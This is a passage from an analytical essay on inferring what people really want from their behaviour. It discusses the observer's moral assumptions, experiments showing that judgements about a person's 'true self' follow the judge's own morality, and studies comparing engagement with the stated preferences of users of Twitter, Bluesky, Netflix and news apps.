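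$$\frac{P(\text{open})}{P(\text{stop})} = e^{\beta\,(V_{\text{open}} - V_{\text{stop}})}$$

where *V* is how much she values each option and β is a positive number that measures how reliably she chooses the better one. If the reader opens the post on 73% of nights, the left side is about 2.7, so β times the difference in value is about 1. With β = 1, opening is worth 1 more to her than stopping. With β = 0.1, it is worth 10 more. If β could be −1, opening would be worth 1 *less*, and she would be the woman who reliably does the opposite of what she wants. The assumption that β is positive excludes her, and her clicks did nothing to support it.

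Skalse and Abate show that, under the standard assumptions, the remaining ambiguity does no harm while the observer stays in the setting he observed, but his conclusions may not hold in new ones. He might therefore learn which posts the reader prefers on the app without learning whether she would rather not have the app.

They also find that slightly wrong assumptions can lead to very large errors, especially assumptions about how much people discount the future. As an invented example, suppose the reader is exactly torn between a pleasure worth 10 tonight and an unpleasant consequence in thirty days. If she discounts the consequence by 1% for each day of delay, it must be about 13.5 when it arrives for the two to balance. If she discounts it by 5% a day, it must be about 47. A small difference in how patient the observer assumes she is would lead him to very different conclusions about how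 much she minds the consequence.

Economists can infer more about people's preferences with more detailed models. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) describes people who choose how much attention to give a decision when attention takes effort. If the model is correct, an economist can infer a good deal about their preferences from their choices and, in principle, can even detect their mistaken beliefs. Some preferences are much harder to infer when the economist doesn't know what people initially believed. The economist has to assume that people allocate their attention sensibly, which is a substantial psychological claim rather than a moral one.

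The theorem is therefore compatible with a lot of successful inference. It shows that the success depends partly on assumptions that behaviour didn't supply.

### Whether the assumptions are moral

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing assumptions *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. They conclude that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. This seems right, but the term covers very different kinds of assumptions.

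The most basic assumption for inferring wants from behaviour is that people tend to do what will get them what they want. It rules out interpreting a woman's behaviour in a way that implies she always fails to get what she wants. Anyone who interprets other people charitably already accepts this assumption, and a person could accept it without any moral beliefs.

An observer also needs to know which choices are mistakes. If the digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for chocolate, that is easy to call a mistake, because almost everyone who learned of the effect would want to correct for it. It is less clear whether inconsistency is a mistake. *Do I contradict myself?* describes someone whose favourite film depends on his mood. Whether this is a defect depends on whether he wants his moods to stop making a difference, and he may not. The same doubt applies to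 Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on the display, and to the Allais gambles. So an observer who treats all inconsistency as error is making a contestable value judgement, though about rationality rather than morality.

Impatience is harder to classify. If someone cares little about how they will feel next month, an observer can count this as part of what they want or as a flaw in how they pursue it. Many people would call it a flaw, but an economist who assumes that people would prefer to be more patient may only be describing her own preference for patience.

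Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that economists should be explicit about the values they rely on when they infer welfare from inconsistent choices. Their advice is sound, but it applies more directly to welfare than to wants. An economist who has described a person's wants without relying on values may still rely on them when he says what would make her better off.

Manipulation provides the best case that inferring wants requires a moral assumption. Suppose a woman buys something after seeing a manipulative advert. The advert may have given her a new want, which she satisfied, or it may have overridden wants that stayed the same. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both accounts can fit everything she does. They suggest describing overriding as putting her in a situation where she acts badly by the standard of her own reward function. But they admit that this description has no natural baseline,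 so failing to make her perfectly rational would also count as overriding her. They add that it doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination. Psychology might explain how adverts work without settling which kinds of influence respect a person, and that looks like a moral question.

To test whether an inference needs a moral assumption, we could imagine two observers who know the same facts about the reader's behaviour and her brain, and who agree about psychology and good reasoning. One thinks that anger at injustice is a duty and the other thinks it is a vice. If they could agree about what she wants while still disagreeing about anger, the inference doesn't need a moral assumption. It does need one if only an argument about the ethics of anger could bring them to agree about what she wants. In that case, moral epistemology could settle their dispute only if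 it could show that one of their views about anger is better justified.

We have some reason to expect agreement in ordinary cases. A con man may have appalling views about what he owes other people and still know what his victims want, because his living depends on it. His success suggests that he can work out what people want without having true moral beliefs. It doesn't show that he can do so without any values, since he probably shares most people's sense of what is worth having, such as money, affection and safety.

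The imagined observers are also more careful than most people. If most people's judgements about what someone wants turned out to vary with their own moral views, this might mean that such judgements require moral assumptions, but it might equally be a bias that careful judges could correct.

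## Whether judgements about true wants follow the judge's own morality

Mark Pierpont, the preacher who condemned his own attraction to men, began by handing out tracts in gay bars. He later travelled the world telling crowds, sometimes of thousands, that gay people could get rid of their desires, though he never got rid of his own. His desires sometimes revolted him almost physically, and he welcomed the revulsion because he believed that God hated sin too.

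Knobe (2011) describes two opposite reactions to this story. One observer thinks that Pierpont has always wanted to be with a man, and that society taught him to see this as forbidden. Another thinks that he is fundamentally a Christian, and that he would betray himself by giving in. Both know the same things about him and agree that he feels the attraction and holds the belief, but they disagree about which of the two is really him. Knobe guessed that each observer finds Pierpont's true self in whichever part of him that observer approves of.

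### Liberals, conservatives and two men called Mark

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested this guess in three experiments. In the first, 130 people read about individuals who had changed, such as a deadbeat father who became a loving one, or the reverse. Participants said whether each change came from the person's "true self" (the deepest part of the person) or "surface self" (what the person had learned from others). They tended to attribute changes for the better to the true self and changes for the worse to the surface self.

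The second experiment used changes that divide liberals from conservatives. Some characters gave up atheism for religion or promiscuity for monogamy, while others stopped denying global warming or gave up sexist views. The 201 participants rated how much they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling him to change, which is close to asking whether he had wanted to change all along. Liberals agreed more about the liberal changes and conservatives more about the conservative ones, though the effect was small.

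The third experiment came closest to Pierpont's situation. Some participants read about Mark, an evangelical Christian who teaches gay people to resist their attraction to the same sex and who is attracted to men himself. Others read about a different Mark, a secular humanist who sees nothing wrong with homosexuality and teaches people to overcome their negative feelings about it, but who has such feelings himself. Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Good Selves, True Selves*, report the two most relevant answers:

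| Which Mark | Who judged | Only his feelings express his true self | Both his feelings and his beliefs do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian attracted to men | Liberals | 57% | 30% |
| Christian attracted to men | Conservatives | 26% | 42% |
| Humanist uneasy about gay couples | Liberals | 38% | 43% |
| Humanist uneasy about gay couples | Conservatives | 68% | 20% |

Conservatives were more than twice as likely to dismiss Mark's beliefs as peripheral to his true self when those beliefs were liberal. Their politics would not have mattered if people always located the true self in feelings, or always in considered beliefs.

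Added together, the last two columns show that between 68% and 88% of each group counted Mark's feelings as part of his true self, including most of the conservatives who read about his attraction to men. The participants' politics mostly affected whether they also counted his beliefs. So liberals and conservatives disagreed about Mark, but less completely than the two observers in Knobe's column.

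### A larger sample

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two experiments with 803 Americans recruited online. Reviewers accepted their plan before data collection began, which left them little room to pick out favourable results afterwards.

In their version of the first experiment, each participant read about four changes for the better, four for the worse and four neutral ones, such as a switch from one kind of computer to another. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. They also rated, on a nine-point scale, how true the person who had changed was now being to the deepest part of himself, and the average ratings were 6.81 after good changes, 5.23 after bad ones and 5.74 after neutral ones.

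The effect was smaller in the replication than in the original. Partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that the type of change accounts for, fell from 0.39 to 0.20 on the forced choice and from 0.33 to 0.22 on the rating scale. This isn't very surprising, because small studies often overestimate effects. But these figures also reflect the answers about neutral changes. The comparison that matters here is between good and bad changes alone, and on the forced choice that gap was no smaller in the replication (0.62 standard deviations) than in the original (0.53).

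Some details don't fit a simple belief that everyone is good deep down. People attributed slightly more than half of the bad changes to the true self. They were more likely to attribute a boss's change to the true self when the boss became worse (59%) than when the boss became better (44%), although the difference on the rating scale was slightly in the opposite direction.

The political result was much stronger than before. These are the average ratings, again on a nine-point scale, of how far each change came from the person's true self:

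| Participants | Changes towards liberal views | Changes towards conservative views |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Partial eta squared for this pattern rose from 0.04 to 0.35. The original experiment made everyone choose between "liberal" and "conservative", but Lee and Feldman also let people call themselves independent, and 160 did. The two remaining groups may have been further apart politically, so this could explain part of the increase. The groups disagreed most about changes towards conservative views. This makes sense, because one of the "liberal" changes was a greedy person becoming generous, and few conservatives would object to that.

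Lee and Feldman left out the experiment about Mark, partly because it involved religion and attitudes that were changing quickly. Their results support the general tendency, but we can't tell from them whether Americans would still divide over Mark as they did in 2014.

### What Jim values

The same pattern appears when people say what somebody values. This is much closer to saying what he really wants than a claim about his true self, which may seem to have little to do with ordinary wants.

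In an experiment published in 2009 by Knobe and Erica Roedder, some participants read about Jim, who believes in racial equality but sometimes feels pulled towards discrimination, acts on the feeling and wishes he could stop. Others read about a Jim who believes in advancing his own race but sometimes feels pulled towards equality and wishes he could stop. The second Jim is a simplified Huckleberry Finn. Neither man approves of his urge, so on Watson's or Frankfurt's account neither values what he feels pulled towards. Participants tended to say that the first Jim did not value discrimination, but they said that the second did value racial equality.

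Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, list three similar findings from earlier studies:

- When someone acts on a desire against his own beliefs, people are less inclined to call him weak-willed if they think the desire is good.
- When someone is cheerful and satisfied with his life, people are more inclined to call him happy if they think he lives well morally.
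- When emotion overwhelms someone, people blame him less for a bad act but don't praise him less for a good one.

They suggest one explanation for all four. People decide which state is good, assign it to the true self, and then work out from there what the person values or whether he was weak. In four experiments with stories borrowed from the earlier studies, judgements about the true self statistically accounted for the differences. This didn't show which judgement came first, so a fifth experiment changed what participants believed about the character's true self and measured the effect on their other answers. According to Strohminger and colleagues, the usual tendency to see the true self as good had disappeared only when people were told outright that a character was bad deep down. Even then, they were less ready to see a bad true self than they normally are to see a good one.

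The result about weakness of will applies to the news reader, who opens an angry post although she has resolved to sleep. A friend who thinks the posts are harmful will probably say that she gave in and really wanted to sleep. A friend who thinks citizens ought to be angry may say that her real concerns overcame a weak resolution. The two friends could disagree in this way even if they knew the same facts about her evening.

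### Misanthropes and students

De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, tested whether the pattern only reflects American optimism. They asked 280 Americans about characters who had changed for better or worse, and measured how misanthropic the participants were. Some participants predicted whether a character would go back to his old ways, and their misanthropy affected their predictions. Others judged whether the character was now being true to himself, and even the misanthropes were more likely to say he was if he had changed for the better. The researchers also compared Americans with people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and found that the tendency was about the same size in all four countries.

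The foreign samples were university students, though. Cognition and Culture's *Anthropological doubts about the moral “true self”* points out that students in Bogotá or Singapore probably understand such a task much as American students do, and may have absorbed Western ideas about the self. The essay draws on first-hand fieldwork in a Romanian village, where people described certain neighbours as immoral deep down, however decent they seemed. The villagers also expected a child born to Roma parents but adopted and raised by Romanians to develop the character they associated with Roma, including a readiness to steal.

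In a reply in Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, Strohminger accepts that racial outgroups, like psychopaths, might be an exception to the belief in a good true self. That would weaken the claim that everyone holds this belief, but it wouldn't make people's judgements about each other's true selves more trustworthy. The villagers' verdict on a child would then depend on their opinion of the child's ethnic group, which is an even worse guide to the child than their politics.

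### The argument for distrusting these judgements

These findings suggest an argument against relying on anyone's claims about what other people really want:

1. Two observers with the same information about a person often disagree about what he really wants because they have different moral views.
2. Their moral views are facts about them, not about him.
3. So their judgements depend partly on something that has nothing to do with his wants.
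4. A judgement that depends on such things is poor evidence about what he wants.

When asked about the Christian Mark, 57% of liberals and 26% of conservatives said that only his feelings express his true self. Hearing someone give this answer should therefore roughly double the odds we give to the speaker's being liberal, but it is much less clear what we learn about Mark.

The argument is reasonable, but the experiments may exaggerate the problem. Judgements influenced by the judge's own morality can still respond to evidence about the person, and these studies weren't designed to measure how well they do. The stories are a few sentences long, and some of Lee and Feldman's participants complained that they didn't know enough about why the characters had changed to judge their true selves. People with so little information will fall back on what they already believe, and they might rely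 on it less if they had known Mark for twenty years.

Falling back on your own values can be sensible. Lewis's principle of charity relies on it, and a person who lives among people like herself will often guess correctly what others want that way. But this doesn't excuse the participants in the original experiments very much, because they read in each story that the character was different from them in almost every way.

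Faraci and Shoemaker raise a different doubt, about whether people really assume that everyone is good deep down. They used stories about Tom, a proud racist who sees a black man fall in the street. In two versions he spits on the man, as his beliefs require. In the other two he goes against his beliefs and helps the man up. Tom also has one of two childhoods: either he grew up in New Orleans, where he learned to respect everyone, or he grew up on an isolated island, where he learned that non-white people were inferior. These are the average ratings, out of 7, from their earlier study:

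| Tom's childhood | Blame for spitting | Praise for helping |
|---|---|---|
| Taught to respect everyone | 6.68 | 4.28 |
| Taught to be racist | 5.40 | 5.40 |

In a new study, 307 people also judged whether the act expressed Tom's true self. They were most inclined to say it did when Tom had learned to respect everyone, chose racism as an adult and spat on the man. They were much less inclined to say so when this same Tom helped the man up. If people automatically treat what is good as part of the true self, they should have been more inclined to say so when he helped.

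Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt, and tend not to blame the true self for a bad act if a bad upbringing or some other outside influence could explain it. If people see no such excuse, they take the act to show who the person is. The stories don't settle whether this explanation is right, because the helpful Tom was acting out of character, and anyone might reasonably think that such an act expressed him less. Faraci and Shoemaker also admit that they didn't include a matching story in which Tom grew up racist, came to believe in equality and then helped.

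If this is right, people consider how someone came by an attitude, which is relevant evidence about him, so their judgements are better founded than the argument above suggests. But those judgements still depend on the judge's morality, since people look for excuses only for what they already think is bad. A liberal can blame Pierpont's church for his belief, and a conservative can blame a permissive culture for his desire.

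### Whether the evaluation is a mistake

One reply to the argument is that nobody has made an error. Two gardeners may know everything about the biology of a poppy and still disagree about whether it is a weed, because a weed is a plant that somebody doesn't want there. The idea of a true self might work the same way. Knobe suggests that the ordinary idea includes a judgement about which lives are worth living. In that case the liberal and the conservative are both using the idea competently, and their disagreement is about homosexuality.

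In one experiment that De Freitas and colleagues describe, participants read about a nation with good laws in some regions and bad laws in others, and tended to say that the good laws reflected what the nation really was. People think in a similar way about bands, universities and scientific papers. A scientific paper has no psychology, so it would be strange to explain judgements about it as a mistake about psychology. It seems more likely that part of what people mean by the essence of a thing is what is good about it. Someone who attributes these judgements to bias could still reply that people make the same sort of mistake about nations as about each other.

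Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What is my "true self"?* objects that who somebody is and what we value in him are separate questions. Some people really are racists or opportunists, and an idea of the true self that rules this out seems a bad one. The essay argues that Pierpont's faith and his desires both define him, since a person can be fundamentally in conflict with himself. He then has to decide which part is worth being faithful to, which is openly a moral question. Between 20% and 43% of each group took a similar view of Mark, saying that both sides of him expressed his true self.

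This seems the most sensible description of Pierpont, but it is an objection to the ordinary idea of a true self rather than to people's competence in using it, so the reply can stand. The description would also make moral epistemology relevant, because if the verdict on Pierpont contains a judgement about homosexuality, getting the verdict right depends partly on being right about homosexuality.

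The verdict can then no longer support the moral judgement. People often tell someone in Pierpont's position that he should accept his desires *because* they are who he really is. If they call the desires his true self because they already approve of them, they are arguing in a circle. The conservative who tells him to resist because he is really a Christian does the same. Each would do better to say what is good or bad about that life, so that Pierpont could answer. If they instead tell him that he secretly agrees with them, he is in the position that worried Berlin.

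### Whether careful judges do better

The other reply accepts that ordinary judgements are biased but denies that careful ones have to be. Doctors measure a fever with a thermometer, so their feelings about the patient don't affect the reading. A philosopher could likewise choose a criterion and apply it consistently. Frankfurt would ask which desire Pierpont identifies with, and the answer is his religious one, whatever Frankfurt thinks of the religion. Someone who locates the true self in stable, unchosen desires will say that Pierpont's attraction to men belongs to his true self, and must say the same of attractions she deplores.

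A criterion helps only if the judge applies it even when she dislikes the result, so we should check whether she does. A liberal who appeals to feelings for Pierpont should also appeal to them for the humanist Mark, and conclude that he is really uneasy about gay couples. If she switches to his considered beliefs, her own morality is still determining her judgement. It may also have influenced her choice of criterion. Philosophers who discuss Huckleberry Finn all know that slavery is wrong, and it would be surprising if this had no effect on which theories they find plausible. Experiments with trolley cases suggest that expertise may not protect them much.

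Even so, a careful judge can do some things that the participants couldn't. She can talk to Pierpont at length, write down beforehand what would change her mind, and ask someone with the opposite moral views to read the interviews. If the two of them agree about what he wants, it isn't because they share a morality. She can do all this without settling whether homosexuality is wrong. It doesn't guarantee an answer, though, because they may agree only that he is torn.

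The reader's sister hasn't taken any of these precautions. She may be right that deep down the reader wants to be rid of the angry posts, but someone who disapproved of the posts would probably believe this whether or not it was true. Her confidence therefore adds little to the evidence from what the reader has said or done.

### Telling bias from competence

Most existing experiments can't show whether moral values bias people's judgements about true wants or whether the concept of a true want is itself evaluative. They compare people with different moral values and find that their verdicts differ, which both explanations predict. A better experiment would also include questions on which one observer can turn out to be wrong.

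Researchers could interview a few hundred people who are torn about their faith, their drinking or their careers, then record what they do and what they regret over the next ten years. Observers with opposed moral views would read the original interviews and predict what happened, with a reward for accuracy. They would then say what each person really wanted, and answer that question again after seeing the ten-year record.

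If moral views distort how people see each other's psychology, liberals and conservatives should make different predictions about what a person will do, each wrong in the direction of their own values, and their verdicts about what the person really wanted should move closer together once they read the record of what the person did. If evaluation is part of the concept of what someone really wants, the two groups could make the same predictions, accept the same record and still reach different verdicts. The study of misanthropes is weak evidence for the second possibility, because participants' opinion of humanity affected what they expected a character to do but not what they said about his true self.

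Observers might also hold on to their verdicts out of stubbornness. To check, researchers could show each observer a matched pair, like the two Marks, and ask about any difference between their answers. Someone using an evaluative idea competently should be able to say, "Yes, I count this desire as really his because I think it's a good one." Someone with a bias would more likely be embarrassed and change an answer, or insist that morality had nothing to do with it. People are good at inventing reasons, so what they do with the ten-year record should count for more than their explanations.

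## What recommender systems learn about wants

Liberals and conservatives disagree about what a stranger really wants partly because their own morals influence their answers. The software that ranks posts on the news reader's app has no morals of its own, and it draws on a record of thousands of her choices that neither her sister nor her friends could match. So if anyone could find out what she wants without judging her, it might be the company that runs the app.

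Most of that record is engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. Before the company can use it to rank anything, someone has to decide what each kind of engagement indicates.

### From behaviour to a ranking

A recommender usually starts with predictions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter, now X, predicted whether a user would engage with each tweet in any of ten ways, such as replying to it, retweeting it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) explains that most recommenders make such predictions by looking for patterns across many users. If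 people who liked one post tend to like another, the software predicts that the next person who likes the first will like the second too.

The company then has to combine the predictions into one score. A simple way is to multiply each by a weight and add up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the app has to put two posts in order, and that lingering always has a weight of 10:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of lingering | Score if a reply counts 20 and a like 1 | Score if a like counts 20 and a reply 1 |
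|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry post | 5% | 4% | 10% | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| In-depth report | 10% | 1% | 8% | 1.10 | 2.81 |

The angry post comes first under one set of weights, and the report comes first under the other. Both rankings use the same predictions, which the company can test by waiting to see what the reader does. It can't test the weights that way, because people often reply to things they wish they had never seen, and nothing the reader does shows whether a reply or a like is the better sign that she wanted the post.

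Companies can avoid choosing weights by hand by showing different rankings to different groups of users and keeping the one that brings people back more often or holds them longer. Someone still has to choose return visits or time spent as the thing to increase. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, that any behaviour fits any set of wants if we assume nothing about how people choose, holds however much data a company has.

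### Longer visits that do less good

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a company that sincerely wants to benefit its users but can see only what they do. It introduces the model with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl. She may love them, or she may hope he will take the bowl away, even as she reaches for more.

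The model divides each user into two selves. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen, while "system 2" looks ahead. System 2 decides whether to open the app at all. Once the app is open, the user sees one item after another. If an item appeals to system 1, she moves on to the next without thinking about it. If it doesn't, system 2 gets a chance to leave. Four quantities determine what happens:

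- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while she is still interested.
- *W* is what she would get from spending the same time on something else, so each item that interests her is worth *v* − *W* on balance.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested. With probability 1 − *q* she has had enough.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1 and so carries her on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the "moreishness" of the content.

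A visit has two stages. While system 2 is interested, the user sees 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that she gains nothing from the items and loses *W* on each one, but she can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This stage lasts for *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. If *S* is system 2's net benefit from the visit and *T* is the number of items she sees, their expected values are

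$$E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the expected benefit would be negative, system 2 keeps her off the app, and both values are zero.

Suppose that *W* = 1, *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.8, and that the company gradually makes its posts more moreish:

| *p* | Expected benefit to the user | Expected length of visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 items |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 items |
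| 0.8 | 1 | 9 items |
| 5/6 | 0 | 10 items |

When *p* is 0, she leaves as soon as she has had enough. When it is 0.8, she stays for an average of four more items, each of which leaves her 1 worse off, and most of the benefit is gone. At 5/6 none is left, and if *p* rises any further, she stops opening the app. The company's records would show her visits doubling in length and then ending without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* varies, the content that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no net benefit.

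Visits can also get longer because the content has improved. If *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises from 0.8 to 5/6, she sees six items instead of five, and her benefit rises from 5 to 6. When *p* rose from 0 to 0.5, her visits also grew from five items to six, but her benefit fell to 4. The company sees the same increase in both cases. The company's desire for profit doesn't cause this problem, since a volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank her posts purely for her own good would have it too.

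Moreishness is not always bad, since posts that are harder to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that *v* = 2 + 0.8*p* and the other numbers stay the same. Her benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero when *p* reaches about 0.9. Her visits get longer throughout, so the company cannot tell from their length when to stop raising *p*.

In the model, users can judge accurately how much good a visit will do them. Real people may overestimate this and keep coming back to an app that makes them worse off. The model also treats users' tastes as unaffected by the app, which leaves out one of the ways people become addicted.

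Kleinberg and colleagues call system 2's preferences the user's "actual" preferences, but they don't argue that these are the real ones. They acknowledge that one could instead describe her as having two inconsistent sets of preferences. This is a fair way to find out what follows from an assumption, but the column of benefits in the table depends on that assumption. A man might plan every evening in advance and resent any hour he didn't plan. If his impulsive self keeps him on a comedy site until ten, in the model this is a loss, though his friends might think he badly needed the rest.

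If system 2 decides whether people come back, return visits are a better sign of benefit than long visits. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender that other researchers designed around this idea, which estimates what people value from the timing of their return visits. But people also open apps out of habit or because their phone buzzed, and those visits may be no better evidence of benefit than clicks are.

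### What Twitter users said about their own tweets

Milli and colleagues tested whether what people engage with differs from what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. They needed this comparison because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

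Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, with the two lists mixed together in random order. One question was whether they wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter. These are the differences between Twitter's ranking and the chronological list, measured in standard deviations:

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
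| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking also selected tweets that were more hostile to the other political side (+0.24) and left readers feeling worse about that side (−0.17). Twitter's own experiments had already found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological one. So the ranking that increased engagement selected political tweets that people said they wanted slightly less than the chronological ones. Across all tweets, though, they slightly preferred Twitter's selection.

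The study measured stated wants about single tweets. Milli and colleagues regard such answers as more reflective than clicks, and they are probably right. But someone rating her twentieth tweet doesn't reflect on it much, and the researchers acknowledge that some people may have got tired. Others may have said no to an angry tweet because they were embarrassed to say yes. The question also couldn't measure whether anyone would rather have closed Twitter.

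The researchers then tested a ranking based on the answers. They scored each person's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring, breaking ties at random. The new lists were less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But this is weak evidence that the answers reflected people's better selves, because almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

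When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced the hostile content without showing people more from their own side. This didn't give users tweets they rated lower, because it only affected the choice between tweets with equal scores. But users hadn't asked for this rule, which reflected the researchers' own view of what is good for public debate.

These results may not hold for a real feed, since there were only twenty tweets to choose from and Twitter had picked about half of them for engagement. People might welcome polite tweets from their opponents if there were more such tweets to choose from. The participants were also younger than most Twitter users and more likely to be Democrats.

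Even so, the re-ranking casts doubt on the assumption that reflection makes people less tribal. Amanda Agan and colleagues had found support for something like that assumption on Facebook, where ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues suggest that loyalty to a political side may be more deliberate. If they are right, a platform that served people's more reflective wants could show them less from their political opponents.

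### Topics, coins and invented readers

*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) studied a mobile news app whose users list the topics that interest them, much as the news reader did. Park compared the lists of 698 users with six months of their clicks. The topic a user clicked most was on that user's list in 77.22% of cases.

Some of that agreement is luck, because anyone who lists plenty of popular topics will often match by chance. When Park shuffled the lists so that users were compared with other people's stated interests, the match was still 61.54%. With random lists of the same length, in which popular topics were more likely to appear, it was 54.81%. A user's own list predicted her favourite topic only about 16 percentage points better than someone else's did.

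Park also compared the topics each user listed with the topics they clicked most, dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. The average was 0.228. Someone who listed three topics and mostly clicked on three, with one in common, would score 1/5, or 0.2. Many users had clicked only a few times, which makes their favourite topics hard to identify, but the average was only 0.31 even among those with at least ten clicks.

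The lists are stated wants and the clicks are evidence of revealed preferences, but neither is very precise. If the news reader lists politics because she wants in-depth reporting but opens only angry political posts, Park's measure counts this as agreement. A click shows that a reader opened an article, not that she read it. It may also reflect the app's layout more than her preferences, since 65.4% of the clicks came from headline sections. On days with a recorded list of recommendations, only 11.29% of clicks were on an article from that day's list, compared with 9.13% expected by chance.

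In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) looked at the quality of sources instead. Americans aged 18 to 24 spent one minute with a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts, half of them from conspiracy pages and other sources the researchers classed as low-quality. The researchers used engagement with these posts to measure revealed preference. Participants then divided ten coins among eight new posts, based on how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but engaged with both kinds about equally.

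The coins improve on an ordinary survey question because asking for more of one thing means accepting less of another. Still, the study can't show how common the gap is. The researchers wanted to interview people who had one, so they excluded four who didn't, and all 20 people in the final sample had a gap. One of them said that liking a single conspiracy post had brought many similar ones.

In the interviews, each participant used fifteen posts to build a feed for an invented person, such as a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old. These feeds put trustworthy sources near the top and resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did. They were about as politically varied as the engagement ranking, unlike the lists that Milli and colleagues built from people's ratings.

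One likely reason is that the participants were choosing for somebody else. Kim and colleagues used invented people partly to reduce the pressure to look good and partly to get judgements about what *should* guide a feed. The participants spent about an hour explaining their reasons, so their feeds come closer to considered values than anything else in these studies. But those values concern what other people should see. Someone can sincerely think a good feed includes both sides and still skip one side in her own feed.

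### Enjoyment, and wants that came from the ranking

Unlike these studies, an experiment on the social network Bluesky changed what people saw for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, one feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest first, and the third gave more prominence to constructive posts and less to toxic posts and people who post constantly.

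The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the newest-first feed. After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. William Brady, who led the study, takes this as evidence against the assumption that people will enjoy themselves less if they see less of the toxic content they like to click on.

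Enjoyment isn't quite a stated want, since people can enjoy things they would rather not have and want things they don't enjoy. But reports of enjoyment do give some independent evidence about whether the engagement feed served its users well. They are harder to dismiss than answers about an imaginary feed, because people were describing weeks of their own experience. The third feed changed several things at once, though, so we can't tell which of them people liked. Bluesky's users also lean to the left. The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so what they said didn't conflict much with those parts of their behavior.

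A recommender might also satisfy wants that it helped to create. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) uses data on two million American Netflix users and about 7,000 titles to estimate that viewing would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended the same popular titles to everyone, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random.

They also compared two probabilities: that someone watches a title after Netflix picks her out and recommends it, and that an average user watches it without a recommendation. They divided the difference into three parts:

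| Source of the difference | Share |
|---|---|
| The people Netflix picks were already more likely to watch the title | 51.3% |
| Recommending a title makes anyone more likely to watch it | 6.8% |
| The people Netflix picks respond more strongly than others would | 41.9% |

About half the difference therefore comes from tastes viewers already had. The last row could mean that Netflix tells people about films they would have wanted if they had known about them, as with Sobel and the pineapple. It could equally mean that Netflix is good at finding people who are easy to talk into another film. Both would increase viewing in the same way. Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom worked for Netflix, say their model doesn't allow precise claims about how much the recommendations are worth to users.

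### Asking users and giving them controls

If engagement is ambiguous, a company could ask people what they want and use their answers to interpret what they do. Before the Twitter audit, its first author, Smitha Milli, worked with other researchers on a method that counts passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts what users say they want to see. If people who linger on angry posts usually say they want fewer of them, lingering would get a low weight, and the in-depth report might move above the angry post.

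This makes people's words the standard for interpreting their clicks, which will often be an improvement. But it would work badly for the local campaigner, whose clicks were a better guide than her words. The company would treat her many visits to the angry posts as noise and adjust her feed in the wrong direction.

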